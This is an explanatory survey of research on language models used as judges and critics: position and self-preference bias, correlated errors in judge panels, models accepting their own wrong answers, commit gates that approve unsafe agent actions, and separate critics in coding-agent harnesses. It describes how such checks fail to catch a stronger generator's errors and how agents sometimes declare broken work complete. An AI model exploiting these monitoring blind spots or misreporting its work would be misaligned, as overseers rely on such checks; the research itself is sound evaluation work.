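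Order affects some newer judges much less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69% of the time. A judge may score close to zero and still be inconsistent, because a preference for the first position on some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second on others. Norman and colleagues also counted how often 16 of the models changed their verdict when the order was swapped. The median was 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in a harder set.

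Lukassen and colleagues found that five judge models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped, but one answer in each pair was known to be better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared news summaries of similar quality and nearly equal length. When their four judges, most of them from 2025, had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they find little difference in quality.

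The preferred position also depended on where the prompt placed the article. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. Zarei and colleagues reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44–65% when they allowed the answer "equal" and had the judge assess each criterion before deciding.

Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries, its verdict changed with their order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and reasoning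 at length before answering largely removes it. Norman and colleagues had switched off built-in reasoning, so their figures may overstate the bias of models that normally use it.

The evidence on whether judge models favor longer answers is mixed. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 judged the padded answer better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. But in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. After the researchers made the lengths almost equal, the longer summary still won 57%.

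A judge may also favour its own writing. This is hard to measure because its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave their own work higher scores and Grok 4.3 gave its own lower ones, but controlling for other differences removed the apparent self-preference.

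*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and hiding the models' names made little difference, presumably because the judge responds to the text itself. A judge's preference for its own style is a separate problem from its missing the same errors as the generator, and it matters less for a second check.

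An author who knows that a model will judge a text can also write it to sway the verdict.

### How a judge can be consistent and still wrong

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable but useless. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges they tested for it, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it also had the strongest position bias and came third from last on questions with objectively correct answers.

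Lukassen and colleagues found the same problem in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models were more consistent than the 2026 language models and 37 times cheaper. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, reduced the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%.

Swapping the order of the answers would expose a judge that always chooses the first one, but some mistakes pass every test of this kind. Suppose the shop's judge also takes "never refund more than the customer paid" as a limit on each refund. It will approve the faulty function every time, even if the shop repeats the question or rewords the prompt. The shop can discover this only by testing the judge on refund functions it already knows to be right or wrong.

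Even then, a simple percentage of correct verdicts can mislead, because a judge gets some right by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For example, if half the refund functions are faulty, a judge that guesses will be right 50% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time then has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

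Norman and colleagues' best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, correcting 84.9% for chance would still give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% excludes every pair that people considered equal.

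A judge's ranking also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Judges have improved greatly on questions with a correct answer. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge based on GPT-4o scored 57%, where guessing would score about 50%. Norman and colleagues used a different prompt and scoring method and measured about 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026.

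Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge correct its score for chance, swap the order of answers and repeat each judgement at least three times. They also advise testing it on at least two sets of questions, one based on preference and one on correctness. The correctness set is more relevant for a judge of code.

### Why a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch

The same judge can be good at checking one model's work and poor at checking another's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from one with two billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answer about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model also judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solution.

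Most judges usually accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and the rate approached 100% for answers from the strongest generators. Their ability to reject wrong answers varied far more. When judging maths answers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator.

Weak generators often make easily visible mistakes, such as a contradiction, a basic arithmetic error or a missing final answer. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum of the two numbers is even. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge rejected this answer.

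Strong generators make fewer such slips. More often they overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so every later step looks right. The faulty refund function, for example, is tidy, checks the amount and is internally consistent, so a judge has to notice what is missing to find the fault.

A judge therefore improves a strong generator's output less than a weak one's. Suppose a weak generator gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. At the rates above, the judge would remove about 27 of the weak generator's wrong answers and only 2 of the strong one's, leaving 13 and 8. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar narrowing on 181 maths problems, where filtering the answers with GPT-4o reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's lead over a 9-billion-parameter one from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

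False rejections have a different cause. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they may reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The probability that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, but GPT-4o rejected that answer because it had calculated 1/5. In 39% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made an error in its own solution.

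Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but on the hardest problems, extra ability improved their judging little. Judges still had difficulty catching strong generators' errors when Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt, used a much larger judge or let the judge reason for longer. All of these models predate 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges. Current judges may well have the same difficulty, though, because newer generators also leave fewer surface errors to find.

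### A stricter judge or a more discerning one?

A judge that rejects more faulty work has not necessarily become better at recognising it. Suppose a judge catches 60% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. The shop tries two new prompts:

- Stricter judge: catches 90%, wrongly rejects 40%, difference 50 points.
- More discerning judge: catches 90%, wrongly rejects 10%, difference 80 points.

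The judge catches the same share of faults with both prompts, but only the second prompt makes it better at telling faulty work from sound work. Informedness measures this ability as the share of faulty work the judge rejects minus the share of sound work it rejects. A judge that rejects everything scores zero, and so does one that guesses.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, used this measure to study how much work a judge should assess at once. Their judges reviewed actions that an agent planned to take in a shop's order system. The researchers took correct plans and replaced the last action with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The judge saw either the correct or the altered version, and between one and eight actions at a time. These are the results for the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B:

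| Actions judged at once | Wrong actions caught | Sound plans rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3 |

Judging eight actions at once gave the best result in the second column, but the judge also rejected 29 of the 31 sound plans at that length, so a rejection was almost no evidence that a plan was wrong. All six judges did best with one or two actions, both here and in a second set of tasks with 200 sound plans. Newer models had the same problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged single actions in the shop, it caught 98.5% of the wrong ones and rejected 3.2% of the sound plans, but it rejected everything when it judged eight at once.

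The judges falsely rejected plans mainly because none of the actions in a batch had run yet, so they could not see what the earlier ones would return. The judges were instructed not to reject a plan for that reason, but they increasingly did. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier actions, Llama's false rejection rate for batches of eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the difference rose from 3 points to 49. Supplying the results helped less in the second set of tasks. A judge that reviews finished work should therefore see the results of each step where they exist.

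Informedness gives equal weight to a missed fault and a false rejection, but the shop may not. If a wrong refund is far worse for the shop than a second look at a sound change, a stricter judge can be worth using even if its informedness is no higher.

### Judging two patches without running them

A judge can also compare a patch with a trusted one by reading both. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked models whether two patches to the same project would pass and fail the same tests. The models could not run the project's code. In one experiment, the researchers compared 200 patches by a coding agent with the developers' own fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Half of the agent's patches were correct, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge:

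| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Measuring how similar the texts are, without a language model | 73% |
| One call with the problem description and both patches | 86% |
| One call that also includes the full text of the changed files | 87.5% |
| An agent that explores the project's code | 87% |
| The same agent with a template for its reasoning | 93% |

The first figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the similarity threshold that worked best on these same patches. Exploring the code helped Opus only when the agent also had to fill in the template. The template requires the agent to state what each patch changes, trace whether each test would pass under each patch and, if it concludes that the patches differ, name a test that gives different results. The extra work nearly doubled the number of steps, from about 20 to 38.

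An example from Django shows why tracing matters. Two patches were supposed to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One calls a function named "format", which in ordinary Python turns a number into text. Without the template, the agent assumed the ordinary meaning and concluded that both patches would print "76" for the year 476. With the template, it looked up the name and found that this Django file defines its own "format" function, which takes a date, not a number, so that patch would crash.

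On a harder set of 170 pairs, chosen because appearances could mislead, the template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. The judge became more discerning, not just stricter, since it recognised more of the differing pairs (83%, up from 79%) and wrongly called fewer of the equivalent pairs different (7%, down from 22%). Informedness therefore rose from about 57 points to 76.

The project's tests are the standard for all these figures. The work on SWE-bench Verified shows that those tests miss many faults, so a judge could predict their results perfectly and still accept a faulty patch. In the experiment with 200 patches, the agent could also read the developers' fix and the tests for it, neither of which the shop has for its new refund feature.

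Ugare and Chandra examined the errors that remained in that experiment. Despite the template, the agent sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it fully. In other cases, an outside library's source code was unavailable, and the agent guessed the library's behaviour from its function names. It also found some real differences between patches but wrongly concluded that they would not affect any test. A critic that can run the code does not have to guess in such cases.

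## How independent is a second model from the first?

Suppose the shop's agents make 100 faulty changes to its software in a year. A judge model catches 80 of them and passes the other 20. The shop then adds a second judge, which also misses 20% of faulty changes when tested on its own. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the second judge misses 20% of the remaining 20, so four faulty changes go live. But those 20 may look right for a reason that misleads both judges. If the second judge misses 60% of them, 12 go live.

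| Faulty changes | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges catch | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first judge catches | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second judge catches | 16 | 8 |
| Both judges miss | 4 | 12 |

Each judge catches 80 of the 100 faulty changes in both columns, so the shop cannot distinguish the two cases by testing the judges separately. It needs the second judge's miss rate on the errors that the first judge missed, which it can measure by collecting faulty changes that the first judge passed and giving them to the second. It needs many such changes, because 12 misses out of 20 would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

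A common measure of the overlap is the correlation φ (phi), which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 if both judges miss exactly the same errors. If each judge misses a share *m* of the errors and both miss a share *b*, then

φ = (b − m²) / (m(1 − m))

In the right-hand column, φ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

### When a model checks its own answers

The overlap should be largest when the generator and the judge are the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case with six small vision-language models. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Then, in a fresh session, it was shown the image, the question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

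A model that accepts almost everything would produce a similar figure, whoever wrote the answers. The researchers therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, for a total of 122,364 judgements, without revealing which model had written each answer. Their analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's mistakes were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

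The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one such odds divided by another. For example, if a judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds of acceptance are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the odds ratio for its own wrong answers is 2.32, the odds rise to 3.48, so it accepts 78% of them. If the odds ratio is 8.53, it accepts 93%, which is far less than 8.53 times the original 60%.

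Part of this effect is a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The extra 7 points suggest that models are also especially prone to accept their own mistakes, but this difference varied widely: it was 26 points for one model and slightly negative for two.

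Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the problem again can fail to correct an error. When Jin and colleagues did this for answers they knew to be wrong, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a follow-up analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote better tests when they couldn't see the faulty program. Whether hiding earlier work helps probably depends on where the mistake comes from. A fresh session removes the influence of misleading text, but a model that misreads a scan will usually misread it again.

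### Testing one distinction instead of judging again

Jin and colleagues propose a repair, MirageCheck, that replaces the general question "Is this answer right?" with a narrow one that distinguishes the answer from an alternative. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, such as that a scan shows fluid in the left lung.

- **Contrast:** The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time says the right lung. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side is the fluid?
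- **Measure:** In a fresh session, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes.
- **Bind:** The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

The second answer therefore determines what to look for but does not count as a vote. The table compares this method with three others, averaged over the six models and five datasets. The middle column follows from the published error rates and balanced accuracy.

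| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 72.9% | 83.9% | 11.0 |
| Solve the problem again and compare | 89.6% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer, then judge | 58.9% | 74.5% | 15.6 |
| Contrast, Measure, Bind | 39.5% | 62.0% | 22.5 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 71.0% for direct judging, and a reduction of 14.6 points from the third method to the fourth instead of the table's 19.4. Either way, the repaired check accepts far fewer wrong answers. It also separates right answers from wrong ones better, since the difference in the last column (the informedness) is double that of direct judging. But it rejects 38% of right answers, up from 16%, and on the hardest dataset it did little better than guessing.

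Accepting a wrong answer does more damage when a model uses the verdict to revise its work. The researchers ran five rounds in which each model answered, judged its answer and used that judgement as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the judge accepted them. At most 5.9% became correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck supplying the feedback, it stayed at 41.3%, so MirageCheck prevented the decline but hardly improved the answers.

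These rates are a poor guide to how large models judge code. The six models are small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Medical images are also unusually hard for such models, which accepted wrong answers about medical images at a rate 22 to 34 percentage points higher than for everyday images. A large model can do far better, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Han and colleagues' experiments when it judged planned actions one at a time.

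The idea behind the repair may carry over to code better than the numbers do, because a computer can do the measuring. Running the two 60-euro refunds in a sandbox shows whether the refund function limits each refund or their total, without relying on a model's perception. But a model still has to identify both readings of the request, and one that always interprets it the same way won't propose this test.

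### Why nine judges can amount to two votes

Another option is a panel, in which several models judge the same work and the majority decides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

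Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated φ for every two judges. The average was 0.391. To see what this does to a panel, suppose that each judge's errors have the same variance σ² and that every two judges have the same correlation φ. The average of *k* judges' errors then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of *n* independent judges would have the variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much, called the effective number of votes:

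n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, the number of effective votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. More judges would add little, since five already provide about 1.96 effective votes and an unlimited number with the same average correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's score on the original set by only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ, the correlation between their errors, to 0.456.

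Agreement among all nine judges was still informative. They were right on 290 of the 319 pairs (90.9%) on which they were unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the pairs that divided them. If their mistakes had been independent, though, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. The shop could therefore reasonably trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one, but shouldn't treat its verdict as proof.

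### What a panel still offers

Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which the shop can identify only by testing the judges on work with known answers. The average member was right on 67.5% of the pairs, 4.5 points below the panel. Without such a test, using a panel protects the shop from choosing a bad judge.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They had a panel of three small models from different companies grade answers to factual questions using a reference answer. On three datasets, the panel's agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while its members averaged 0.736, 0.885 and 0.840. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two of the datasets.

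The panel scored higher than GPT-4 on all three datasets, at about an eighth of the price. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. On another set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that the judges scored their own answers most generously. Combining the three judges' scores reduced this bias.

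Ambiguous labels may also make judges look less independent than they are. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that "A man plays guitar on a stage" implies "A man is performing for an audience", and the other 45 say that it doesn't settle the matter. If the majority answer becomes the label, nine judges who side with the 45 will all be marked wrong, and their defensible opinion will be counted as a shared error.

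In Kohli's data, the nine judges had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. That is more than the 2.18 for all pairs, but still far from nine. When the judges chose between two answers and the correct choice was settled, they had 1.99.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on sentences from the same three sources. Counting each verdict as right or wrong once again gave about two effective votes. The paper then compared the judges' votes with the full split of human opinion, so siding with a large minority counted as a smaller error than choosing a label that almost nobody had picked. The panel reproduced this split as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and extending the trend to any number of judges gave at most 4.0 people.

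The choice of judges mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes. This improved the panel's accuracy in every case, though by at most 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

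Grading errors have a similar effect to ambiguity. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured shared errors among six models, each from a different company, on a task that required finding answers in documents. The average φ was 0.43 against the original answer key, but 0.21 after a provisional review of the disputed grades. By Kohli's formula, the six models would have 1.9 effective votes before the review and 2.9 after it. Both figures are rough because there were only 41 questions.

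### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A judge from another company may still share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared errors in more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

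Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a good exam question includes a wrong option that both people and models tend to choose. But models also shared more errors when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. More accurate models shared more errors with each other even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one from another company may therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may match a strong generator's.

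Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a judge, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Company was also a poor guide to independence in Kohli's panel. Judges from the same company had an average φ of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges with a combined 1.93 effective votes.

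*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar result. A Gemma judge's errors resembled those of a large Qwen judge more closely than a smaller Qwen judge's did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The second stages whose errors differed most from the original judge's helped most, improving results by 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the most similar. The comparison covers only six set-ups, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

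*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists some reasons why models from different companies can fail in the same way on code. They may have learned the same published solution, follow the same misleading rubric, or lack the same information about the state of the project.

### Tests on code and mathematics

Few experiments on code compare a second model with a second run of the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes this comparison using the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, which are spread across ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude, reviewing them in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors and missed 94.

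A second Claude review found only 8 of the 94 errors that the first had missed, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of those 94 errors, compared with 57% of all 150, so its mistakes overlapped with Claude's. Even so, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews together found 76 of the 145 errors, while one GPT-5.4 review and one Claude review together found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison started with the one that found 56.

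The advantage did not extend to code. On the ten programs, Claude's F1 score was 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same instructions and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored over 40% and Claude 24.5%. An automatic procedure matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The procedure could credit a review that pointed to the right line but gave the wrong explanation.

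Other tests on code suggest something similar but are inconclusive. *X-Coder* (2026) compares voting among solutions from one model family with voting among solutions from several on 500 programming tasks, and concludes that mixing families reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had groups of up to six models review database queries and accept a query only if every model approved it. Small groups of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries than single judges did, but the result depended heavily on which models were in the group.

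In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), two models from different families reviewed the same code, and each found problems the other missed. As is common in such comparisons, nobody ran either model twice, so the differences might be no larger than those between two runs of one model.

In mathematics, *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports on a search for a proof in which a Gemini model and a GPT model checked finished attempts. Gemini approved three of twelve, each of which claimed to settle an open problem, and GPT rejected all three. GPT alone would have blocked these attempts too, but it approved none of the twelve, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT recognised the errors or would have rejected a correct proof as well.

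The system in *Theoria* (2026) accepted 105 answers to expert-level exam questions, nine of which disagreed with the answer key. A separate check by Claude Opus accepted three of those nine, and one by OpenAI's Codex accepted four, so each caught more than half of the apparent errors the system had let through. Opus also rejected 22 of the 96 answers that matched the key, and Codex rejected 14. Nine cases is a small sample, and some of the disputed questions turned out to be ambiguous.

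### A new model or new evidence?

Two judge models from different companies can agree on a wrong verdict because they were given the same wrong information. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second check gains from using a different model and how much from using a different source of data. In their simulation, agents proposed actions such as changing the layout of a database. An action could be unsafe because something had changed since the agent looked. For example, a manager might have withdrawn an approval that still appeared in a stored copy of the records.

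Two checks reviewed each action, and both had to approve it. One was always a small Qwen model whose data came from the same original source as the agent's. The researchers varied the other:

| Other check | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

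Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 11 for changing the model. Part of the different model's apparent benefit came from rejecting more overall, since with an independent source, switching from the same model to a different one cut the share of tasks completed safely from 45.3% to 27.5%.

The source had a large effect because many of the faults that the researchers chose to simulate came from outdated data. A second source wouldn't help a judge that misunderstands the request. For the shop, a second source would matter if two judges reviewed Tuesday's refund using a copy of the order database that was missing Monday's refund. Both would see a customer who had received nothing back, and both could approve the payment, even if the judges came from different companies.

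An independent source also has to be correct, and the judge has to be able to use it. When every source in the simulation was out of date, two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. In another test, on questions about financial tables, one small model rejected every answer, while the other approved 17% of the wrong answers with a corrupted table and 20% with the correct one.

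## Does an evaluator pass improve the finished work, and at what cost?

In an evaluator pass, a critic examines finished work and the generator repairs the problems the critic found. The critic's findings are worth little until the generator acts on them, and a repair can break something that worked. The value of the pass depends on how many more tasks the generator solves with it than without it, and on how much the extra work costs.

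### Self-correction without new evidence

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

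The models could not identify which of their answers were wrong. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. In the multiple-choice test, the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to look for problems could lead it to choose one of them.

Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because it never revised a correct answer. Debate between models did not help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another for two rounds produced nine answers per problem and reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

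These models had no information beyond their own text. A critic that can run a program can give the generator a failing test case instead of a judgment.

### Four points at which to check

The broadest comparison of such checks comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides when its work is finished. The researchers tried 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs such as configuring a web server. They planned three runs of every task. The designs intervene at four points:

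- Opening instructions tell the agent, before it starts, to run its finished work and look at the result.
- Reminders to do the same arrive during the work, either after each edit or every few turns.
- A final self-check reopens the work when the agent tries to finish, or shortly before its time runs out. The agent examines its own work in the same session.
- A separate critic starts in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes. It can run its own tests in the agent's sandbox, but it may not alter the work. If it objects, the agent gets its findings and one chance to repair the work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

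The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a low-priced model from Alibaba. Without these additions, the agents solved on average 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average change in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the addition.

| Design | Terminal-Bench: change | Cost | SWE-bench: change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
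| Opening instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Final self-check on an early request (1 design) | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Final self-check after a rejection (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

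The other four final self-checks gained between 0.7 and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and between −0.5 and 1.5 on SWE-bench.

The rejections are bluffs. The harness sends the agent a message that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place. Agents then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86–96% of these runs. Accuracy rose even though the message gave no hint of what might be wrong, so part of the benefit of a final check comes from the additional work, whatever the check finds. On SWE-bench, the best bluff gained 6.2 points and the best critic 6.6.

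The critic's clearer advantage is its low cost. It can approve sound work, so the agent doesn't have to reopen it. Because the critic starts only after the agent has finished, it can only add to the total cost. A cost ratio of 1.00 presumably means that the added cost was smaller than the random variation between runs.

Instructions and reminders add little overhead, but the agent still decides what to check. Without prompting, the agents ran a recognisable check between one edit and the next at most 14% of the time. When reminded after each edit, they nearly always ran something within two turns, though not always the right thing. In one task, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. After several reminders, it confirmed that the output was unchanged and that the query took 0.76 seconds instead of four minutes. It still failed the task because the grader's limit was about 0.64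 seconds.

### What the critics caught, and what self-checking broke

The critic's instructions tell it to list the task's requirements, give each a weight and test the finished work against each one. It has to calculate the expected results from the task, without reusing the agent's code.

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date, ran its tests and declared the task complete. In the run without a critic, it failed the grading. In another run, the critic tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and got no match. The agent's first repair also failed, but after more debugging it saved a pattern that passed.

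MiniMax-M2.5 also caught this error without a second model. In a third run, it received only the bluff that its work was incomplete. It then wrote more tests, tried a date before the address and repaired the pattern.

The second error the critic caught was more obscure. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that both would write identical data files. The agent tested a valid and an invalid transaction, and the files matched. The critic then ran a differential test on the two programs, choosing as input a purchase that cost more than the buyer's balance. The COBOL program kept the balance in a field with no place for a sign, so it wrote 1999998820. The Python program wrote −1999998820, one character too long for the field. The agent reproduced the difference, corrected the number format and passed.

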